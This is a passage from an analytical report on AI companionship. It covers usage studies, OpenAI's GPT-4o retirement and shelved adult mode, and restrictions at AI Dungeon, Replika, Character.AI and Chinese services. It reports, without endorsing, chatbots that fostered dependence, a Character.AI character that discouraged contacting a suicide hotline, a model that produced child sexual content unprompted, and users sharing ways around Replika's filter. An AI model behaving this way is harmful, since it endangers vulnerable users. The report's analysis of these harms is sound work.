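Fang and colleagues then compared people who had used ChatGPT for similar amounts of time. Those who used either the neutral or the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, and those who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that warmth causes dependence. At high levels of use, though, the advantages of voice disappeared, and people using the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who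 chose their own.

These comparisons may make the engaging voice look better than it is. People with that voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. If the voice led people to talk longer, and talking longer made some of them dependent, then comparing only people with similar usage leaves out part of the harm the voice caused. Adjusting for time is reasonable for comparing a minute of voice with a minute of text, but a developer choosing a default voice needs to know its total effect, including the extra minutes.

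The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less, and had more emotional dependence and problematic use. Daily use was most strongly linked to emotional dependence. Phang and colleagues found that the tenth of participants who used it most had become significantly more dependent and less sociable. The most common setting in this group was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic.

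### Why heavy use doesn't show what caused what

Fang and colleagues chose the voice and the topic for each participant, but the participants decided how much to talk beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use could have made people lonelier, or lonely people could have talked more. Something else, such as a breakup, could have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

Suppose that lonely people score 3.5 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, use ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day and improve to 3.2. Other people score 2.0, use it for five minutes a day and stay the same. The heavy users are still much lonelier than the light users, even though ChatGPT helped only the heavy users. Some evidence suggests that lonely people choose these products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of student users in which 90% were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable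 students.

Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. That would correct the error in the example, but not one caused by something that happened later. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Personality could matter too. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of it, which might reflect an effect of those products or a lasting tendency to bond with them.

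Following people for longer helps to some extent. *Living with AI Companions*, which linked sustained use to lower wellbeing, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers argue that AI companions displace human contact.

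The effect they estimate by this route is small. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations. How involved people were at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and final wellbeing in the same survey, so they couldn't show which changed first. Someone who lost friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot afterwards.

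Loneliness and the use of AI companions may each increase the other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to a companion because they were lonely and then became more cut off from others as they kept using it. To measure the second step, researchers would need to vary how much people use a companion they already have, for example by paying a random half of volunteers to cut their use for a month. If those people became less lonely, the better explanation would be that the companion had been displacing contact with other people, whereas if they became lonelier, it had probably been helping.

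### Rare distress and what averages hide

OpenAI published its estimate of emotional attachment to ChatGPT in October 2025, together with two estimates of acute distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these weekly rates, which Platformer converted into numbers of people:

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
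| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once. OpenAI called the numbers initial estimates that might change materially, and it does not appear to have published newer ones.

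Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are unhealthily attached to ChatGPT, and a classifier finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,800 people it flags would be flagged by mistake. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many people who are in danger. What counts as unhealthy attachment is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and a conversation may reveal little about these.

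The rates also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among 800 million weekly users, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any given week, and some of them will tell the chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people before and after they start.

Even so, at these rates the trials could miss severe harm. If 0.15% of people develop an unhealthy attachment, a trial with 981 participants would include one or two of them, too few to change the average much. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of warm models on emotional health at zero, with a margin of about 0.05 standard deviations either way. If the warm models had made one person in a hundred worse by a full standard deviation, a large decline, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 standard deviations, which the trial could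 not have distinguished from no effect.

An average can hide large benefits in the same way. If one person in 25 had gained a full standard deviation, the average would have risen by 0.04 standard deviations, still within the margin. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 improve by half a standard deviation and 50 decline by a full one, the average change is zero. Some people seem to have more to gain than others. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites research on structured mental health programmes in which chatbots reduced anxiety and improved wellbeing, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support from others.

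A warm manner might comfort one person and encourage another to withdraw from friends, so it is hard to choose one personality for everybody. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

A product can meet a need and create demand for itself in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues that sorted AI companion users into types. One type, "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. A developer who asked these users only about loneliness or only about compulsive use would miss one of the two effects.

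## How did OpenAI act on what users had made of ChatGPT?

OpenAI has twice had to decide how far to support uses of ChatGPT that it had not planned for. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o, and when people who had come to rely on the model protested, it gave them part of what they asked for. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that adults would soon be able to use ChatGPT for erotica, but OpenAI has not released that feature.

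### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu calculates that only the original ChatGPT model may have been the default for longer. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Subscribers could no longer choose GPT-4o or other older models. Instead, an "autoswitcher" picked a version of GPT-5 for each prompt. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints filled a Reddit question session Altman had set up to discuss GPT-5, and that some people announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. Altman later said the autoswitcher had been down for part of the launch, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Some of the early anger may therefore have been about this fault rather than the loss of GPT-4o.

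Platformer called the response to GPT-4o's removal the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. On 10 August, three days after the removal, Altman said GPT-4o would return. Only paying users got it back, through a setting called "show legacy models", and Altman told them that usage would help determine how long it stayed.

In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he also wrote that users' attachment to AI models "feels different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology. He admitted that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake, but the people he mentioned were those who depended on them "in their workflows", rather than those who were attached to them.

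### Emotional conversations go to other models

Soon after bringing back GPT-4o, OpenAI stopped letting it answer everything. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced that OpenAI would send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. In OpenAI's tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to prompt into breaking them.

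By the end of the month OpenAI was describing the practice more broadly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". In his statement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Turley said that the switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

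There was a good safety argument for this, because in Keeman and Keeman's tests GPT-4o was worse than a newer model at recognising that someone was in danger. But for people with a companion on GPT-4o, the switch changed who they were talking to at the most personal moments. If someone sends 40 messages in an evening and the system reroutes the four about a bereavement, GPT-4o still answers 90% of the messages, but none of the four that matter most to the user.

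OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two further changes that October. The company trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to match the reasoning model at handling distress, and began sending it many of the conversations in which users showed distress. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even with users who see the model as a companion. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut by 65–80% the responses in sensitive conversations that fell short of its standards.

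Users were still asking for GPT-4o in late October, when questions about it outnumbered all others at a public session with Altman, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Altman said some users loved the model, but that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised paying adults would keep access for the time being, and said he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models they liked more.

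### Which requests OpenAI met

OpenAI had promised a warmer GPT-5 in August, and GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the main version as "warmer by default". Users could also choose among eight styles, including Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Efficient. OpenAI said it had based these styles on how people already steered the model. This is close to Dix's advice to learn from appropriation, because people had been writing their own instructions to get a certain tone and OpenAI turned the popular ones into settings.

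A small group of users could also adjust how warm or concise ChatGPT's replies were and how many emoji they contained. By 19 December, OpenAI was offering controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji more widely, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere, particularly "creative ideation", and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now considered the improvements in place.

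| What users asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A warm tone | Made GPT-5.1 warmer and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Help with creative work | Strengthened support for creative ideation, by its own account |
| A choice of model | Restored GPT-4o for subscribers, then retired it after six months |
| Notice before a model goes | Gave 15 days for GPT-4o, and later 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3 |
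| The same companion | Moved existing conversations to newer models and discouraged emotional reliance |

In its January post, OpenAI doesn't mention relationships and treats what people liked about GPT-4o as a style it could reproduce in another model. But the most common reason in the protest posts was trust and a continuing relationship. Users can turn up the warmth if they want a friendlier assistant, but someone who wants "Rui" back has only the chat history and a different model to continue it.

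*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributed some of the dissatisfaction with GPT-5.2 to guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship people had formed with GPT-4o. Some users were therefore complaining about a change that OpenAI had made on purpose.

OpenAI gave users uneven notice before retiring models. When it introduced GPT-5.1, it gave subscribers three months to move from GPT-5 and promised "plenty of advance notice" of future retirements. GPT-4o's users, who had protested about a sudden removal, got about two weeks. In OpenAI's defence, these users had known since August that the model might be retired. But OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, so anyone who had rebuilt a companion on this warmer replacement had to move it again within four months of the model's release.

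Some people tried to keep GPT-4o by other means. It remained available through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own products, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that users were setting up home-made versions with it. These may not have been quite the model they knew, because OpenAI removed the API version that corresponded to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT four days after the retirement, as Wu notes. The most recent fixed version still available was from November 2024. Businesses and schools could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

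### What the 0.1% figure shows

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by low use. It wrote that most people's use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that just 0.1% of users were "still choosing GPT‑4o each day".

The number of people behind this figure is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal wrote that it could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI did not say whether the figure was a share of daily or weekly users. 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people.

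Most of ChatGPT's users had no way to choose GPT-4o. Free users had lost it in August. The Journal reported that subscribers had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu each time they started a chat. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who had access, but suppose it was 5%. Then

0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day. If 10% had access, the answer would be 1%, and if 2.5% had access it would be 4%.

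A daily figure also undercounts people who didn't use the model every day. If everyone who relied on GPT-4o used it two days a week, two sevenths of them would use it on an average day, so a daily rate of 2% would mean that 7% of those with access were using it.

OpenAI had also made the model less useful for some of the people who wanted it most by sending their emotional messages to another model. Others may have kept the default or left ChatGPT. If a restaurant moves a dish to a members-only menu and sometimes serves something else to people who order it, sales will fall even if customers like the dish as much as before. Low use after such changes can't show that demand was low to begin with or that the replacements had satisfied people.

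The figure is still evidence that few subscribers cared enough about GPT-4o to pick it every day. In the example, 98% of those who could choose it on a given day chose another model, even though Altman had said that usage would affect how long it stayed, which gave devoted users a reason to keep selecting it. But a count of users can't show how much those few would lose.

OpenAI argued that retiring models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had also found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models, a reason the company left out of its post. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts and other serious harm involving ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe the suits pushed OpenAI to act, but the company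 has not confirmed that.

If safety was a main reason, the 0.1% figure mattered less than the post implied. OpenAI could have justified retiring a dangerous model even if a tenth of its users chose it every day, and the small number mostly made the decision easier. But judging the model's safety also means counting the people it helped. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and led him to repair his relationship with his parents. To say whether removing GPT-4o made users safer overall, OpenAI would need to know how often it helped and harmed people, and how often a newer model would have done each.

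### The promise of an adult mode

OpenAI had begun to loosen its rules on sexual content before it removed GPT-4o. In February 2025 it changed the Model Spec to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts and presented the change as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025). Altman was warier about building a product around sexual content. In August he told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, although such things could "juice growth".

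Two months later, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He also said that a coming version would act more like a friend if users wanted it to. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company planned to estimate each user's age from their behaviour. Users whose age it was unsure of would get the version for under-18s until they proved they were adults.

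Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan she thought OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users". She also suggested the announcement was partly a message to those who had protested over GPT-4o. OpenAI published no figures on demand, and there was little public evidence. Nolan cites the Harvard Business Review ranking, which was based on forum posts, and an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had raised their share of a market once dominated by OnlyFans from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. The Ark estimate suggests that people will pay for sexual AI products, but those customers chose products built for that purpose.

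It is also doubtful that the protesters wanted erotica. Wu's categories for their demands don't include it, and sex was rarely the main motive even on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The friendlier manner that Altman promised the same week was much closer to what they had asked for. By combining the two, OpenAI risked mistaking a desire for company for sexual interest.

In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult version to the first quarter of 2026 so that the company could improve its age prediction, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. In its January post on retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI said it was still working on the adult version. In early March, the company postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on things that mattered to more users, including improvements to intelligence and personality,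 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company told the newspaper it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision.

The adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content still applied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* do not list an adult mode among the changes from 21 September to 30 October. OpenAI did launch a more restricted version for teenagers in August, which Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) describes.

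### Why OpenAI shelved it

Much of what we know about the decision to shelve the erotic chatbot comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. OpenAI declined to comment further when AFP asked, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

These accounts don't suggest that demand had fallen. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts that some investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They were judging what the demand was worth to OpenAI, and plenty of people might want erotica from ChatGPT without bringing in enough money to justify the risk.

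Concern about safety was strong, but it was based on expert judgment rather than new data. OpenAI's council of advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed adult mode, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted research because there was little hard data on how intimate chats affect people. There was also little when Altman announced the feature in October, so OpenAI seems to have changed its mind about how much evidence it needed before a launch.

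The age checks were a more concrete obstacle. The Decoder reported that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors a week could have got into the adult version. OpenAI could have reduced that number by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but then more adults would have had to prove their age. Requiring identification would have avoided much of the guesswork but reduced users' privacy. The age problem explains the December delay well, but it explains an indefinite hold less well, since OpenAI could have waited for better checks.

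OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and the engineers also found this harder to reverse than they expected. When they trained the models on data that included such material, the models wrote about illegal acts as well, such as incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out.

Commercial focus fits the timing best. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week, and Reuters' Sriram described both decisions as part of a turn towards core products. OpenAI had already delayed erotica in March to prioritise work for larger groups of users. But commercial and safety reasons are hard to separate, because harm to users also harms the company. In the week it closed Sora, OpenAI told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business. An erotic chatbot that worsened emotional dependence or reached children would have added to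 those risks.

Most plausibly, the objections over safety and age made the feature expensive, and OpenAI did not expect to earn enough from it to justify the expense. If so, the decision is weak evidence about whether adults have a legitimate interest in AI erotica.

### Serving part of a practice

A developer can accept some parts of companionship and reject others. OpenAI dropped GPT-4o but kept its warmth, and it sent emotional messages to a different model from the one that handled ordinary messages. It planned to offer erotica only to adults and only as text, while keeping its restrictions on explicit images, audio and video, as Parameter reported.

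In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to end fewer replies with teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Users probably lost little, because a similar trick in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues kept people chatting for longer but didn't make them enjoy it more.

Warmth is harder to separate from attachment. The Journal observed that GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm seemed to come from the same tendency to build emotional connections. Warm models produced more attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a user who turns up ChatGPT's warmth may develop some of the reliance that ChatGPT is supposed to discourage under the Model Spec. But the warm models in that trial combined several traits, and a model that was kind without pretending to have feelings might comfort people and create less attachment. A developer could test this by varying one trait at a time.

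Treating a use of ChatGPT differently depending on the person or the moment also requires telling those people or moments apart, and mistakes matter more when the two treatments differ more. An age check that classifies a 15-year-old as an adult gives a child the wrong product, and a router that classifies a sad scene in a story as a crisis interrupts a harmless roleplay.

Users may also value the combination more than any of its parts. The creative professional who lost GPT-4o may be content with a newer model that writes well and sounds friendly, while someone who had a companion may get the same features and still feel that somebody is missing. To find out, OpenAI could have asked former GPT-4o users how they were doing a few months after the change, and compared those who adjusted the warmth settings with those who didn't. In its posts on GPT-5.1 and on GPT-4o's retirement, it reported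 only that it had added the controls and that most people had moved on.

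## What happened when such uses were restricted?

OpenAI did not report how the people who relied on GPT-4o fared after it retired the model. Other restrictions have left more evidence. In 2021 the makers of the game AI Dungeon began filtering its stories. Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers in late 2025, and in July 2026 Chinese companies closed services that let people build AI companions.

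Most of these uses were not strictly repurposing. Replika's makers sold it as a companion, Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters, and the Chinese assistants had a feature for creating them. These cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when people lose such a use than of why they turn to a general-purpose model for it.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what they want to do and a language model continues the story. According to TechSpot, its players were more interested in writing personal stories than in playing a game. In 2020 the game's maker, Latitude, gained access to OpenAI's GPT-3. Latitude's founder, Nick Walton, soon noticed that the game was producing stories about sexual situations involving children.

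*OpenAI and Filters*, an account by AI Dungeon's developer, Latitude, reports that the company learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories. Latitude approached OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, and OpenAI changed its policy to forbid such stories. Latitude agreed with the rule but had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence in general.

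The rushed filter flagged many innocent stories. An automated system banned some players by mistake, and staff read private stories to check for violations. One player, quoted by Utah Business, wrote that a ban on underage content "might be perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but feared that Latitude would keep extending its rules. The next day the company said that the filter targeted only sexual content involving minors. It also promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database.

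The model generated some of the forbidden text. Players discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt GPT-3 to the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's original model had been trained on unsafe data too. The game therefore kept adding forbidden content to players' stories, and some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written.

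Some players published forbidden stories, so there was real misuse. But anyone who counted such stories in Latitude's logs would have overestimated how many players wanted them, because the model tended to start them by itself. The same could happen with any other behaviour that a model tends to start, such as flirting.

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and later changed its main supplier. Under the policy in the AI Dungeon guidebook, nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories or punishes players for them. Instead, the model writes several possible replies to each input, and the game can skip any that break a narrow rule against promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children. This protects players from wrongful bans, but Latitude learns much less than it could about who tries to get such stories.

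### Replika

When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users lost a feature they had paid for. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that the feature came with a subscription costing about $20 a month, and that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their AI companion.

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy. Companions that used to take part in it now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

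The Debrief gives complaints about sexually aggressive content as another reason for the removal. If so, some users found the same feature unwelcome. But almost all respondents in the study The Debrief describes said the removal had damaged their wellbeing and their connection to the AI.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023. They used language models to sort the posts by tone and emotion, and a list of phrases such as "I feel alone" to find posts that mentioned mental health problems.

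| Posts about Replika | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts, per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts, per day | 24 | 60 |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Share mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

Negative posts rose sixfold, but people also posted four times as much, so the negative share of all posts rose from about 25% to 38%. That share had barely changed over the same weeks of 2022, and another Replika update in June 2023 produced no such rise, so the increase was neither seasonal nor a typical response to updates.

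Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness explicitly, 60 linked it to changes in the companion, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

The rise in posts about mental health is worrying, but it came to 63 posts after the change, compared with 321 that mentioned refunds. We can't tell from these counts how many users were in distress. Someone in a crisis may not post, and people who join a forum about Replika are probably more attached to it than most. The data also stop at the end of February, so they don't show whether people recovered or whether getting the feature back helped.

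In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Losing their Replika averaged 64, higher than losing a favourite app, car or game character but lower than losing a pet, which averaged 75.

Grief like this is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that the companion was good for the person. People also grieve for partners who treated them badly, and giving up a harmful habit often makes someone feel worse at first. We would expect distress whether Replika had met a need or was merely habit-forming. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow users for months and see whether they were better or worse off without the companion.

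### Character.AI

Character.AI was very popular with children from the start. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with its characters, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform had caused his breakdown and death. Other families sued, claiming their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

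The lawsuits contain allegations and can't show how common such harm was, but there is separate evidence that the product was unsafe. Shortly after Garcia sued, journalists at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide on the platform, which claimed to be safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Their profiles often advertised skill in preventing suicide, but their roleplays romanticised suicide. One character discouraged the journalists from contacting a suicide hotline.

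In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation.

The available evidence doesn't show that the ban caused the bankruptcy. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It cited high costs, potential liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators in a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Neither explanation mentions the loss of teenage users.

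*当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites a Reuters report that Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8–9 million a month, or about 70 cents per user each month. De Freitas and colleagues had put its active users at 28 million in 2024, so the audience may have shrunk by more than half, although the two figures may not count the same thing. Even if it did shrink, competition or safety changes could explain the fall as well as the ban could. For developers, the losses show that many people can want a service without paying enough to keep it running.

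Character.AI expected to complete a sale by early December 2026 and said it would wind down the platform if nobody offered to keep it going. If it shut down, adults who had never broken a rule could lose their characters too.

### China's rules and the closures

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued rules for AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. The full text is available in Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Its main provisions on companionship are:

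- Providers may not pander to users so heavily that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
- They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.
- They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other services of this kind to children under 14.
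- They must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not keep them talking when they ask to leave.
- They must let users copy their chat history, and must announce a closure in advance if they can.

The rules don't ban companions for adults, and they encourage companionship services for older people, but the biggest companies closed their services anyway. 付 and 冯 (2026) reported in *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！南都曾揭露虚拟伴侣乱象* that Tencent ended the service in its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would end theirs, in Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July. ByteDance attributed the closure to a product adjustment.

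*字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), an Economic Observer report republished by 虎嗅网, gives a fuller explanation. Doubao had 345 million monthly users and Qwen 166 million, and people had made an enormous number of characters on them. Users could turn even a character meant as a tool into an emotional partner, so the companies would have had to monitor nearly everything. Closing the feature was the easiest way to avoid the risk. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters, where it could meet the rules on companionship without applying them to its main assistant.

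The closures therefore happened partly because repurposing was possible. A rule written for companions can apply to a general-purpose assistant if people can turn almost anything in it into a companion. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan probably wouldn't have worried companies of this size on its own, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Others complained to the companies, deleted the apps in protest or urged people to phone the authorities. Some suspected that the government wanted to stop AI from distracting women from having children, though the report contains no evidence of this.

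A month after the closures, journalists interviewed more than ten users for 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant, often worked until nearly one in the morning and then wrote to her AI companion, Airui. She had told nobody about him. After he disappeared, she reread their old messages at night until she fell asleep.

Some people had used the feature to recreate loved ones who had died. One woman told 紫牛新闻 (*把逝去亲人“留”在AI里的人*, 2026) that losing a character based on her grandfather felt like losing him again. Another, whose boyfriend had died in June, used a character based on him often at first and later only when she missed him badly. She compared it to a painkiller and said she knew it couldn't replace him. Her declining use suggests that such products don't always lead people to use them more, although the character existed for only a few weeks.

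The closures also affected people the rules were meant to protect. The Economic Observer described Ruirui, a school pupil who had been bullied and who lost a character she had designed and talked to for more than 200 days. The character had given her comfort she couldn't find elsewhere. The newspaper also reported that earlier companion apps in China had shown teenagers sexual content and charged users to unlock intimate scenes, so a regulator could reasonably want to keep teenagers away from those apps.

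The rules may also have changed how users describe their motives. 冷杉RECORD observed that protesters seemed to avoid the word "love". They said they had no emotional dependence on the characters and were defending their digital intellectual property. When the authorities treat dependence as a harm, people who want a companion back have a reason to deny being dependent, so what they say after a ban may be a poorer guide to what they valued.

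### Where the demand went

After Replika removed erotic roleplay and the Chinese companies closed their services, at least some people kept looking for what they had lost. Replika users shared ways around the filter, and De Freitas and colleagues later recruited participants from Reddit communities such as "replikarefuge" and "replika_uncensored". In China, people saved years of chats and tried to rebuild their companions on other apps or on their own computers. Others, including Cheng Yu, said goodbye. People who give up are harder to notice than people who move, because they don't appear in another company's logs.

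For AI Dungeon, the evidence is less direct. Fortune interviewed 18 AI developers and founders and described an "uncensored AI economy" spurred first by OpenAI and then by Meta's release of its open Llama model. Some of these services offer sexual roleplay involving children, which Latitude had tried to stop. The large share of roleplay on open models also fits the idea that people go elsewhere for uses that are restricted. But many users of these services may never have played AI Dungeon.

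Bans on minors are easy to evade when a service doesn't check ages properly. Several companies had announced limits on open-ended chat for minors before China's rules, according to 环球网's commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*. Journalists found the apps' modes for minors often did little, because they didn't require proof of identity.

Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on how many people move and where they go. Suppose a share m of a service's users move to another service that is k times as risky, and the rest stop. If losing the original service does no harm in itself, total harm falls only when

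m × k < 1.

If 30% move to a service three times as risky, harm falls by 10%, but if the service is four times as risky, harm rises by 20%. In both cases the first company would record no further incidents and could think the restriction had worked. A separate app such as Maoxiang may do better, because it keeps some users on a service where the rules still apply.

### Whether notice and export helped

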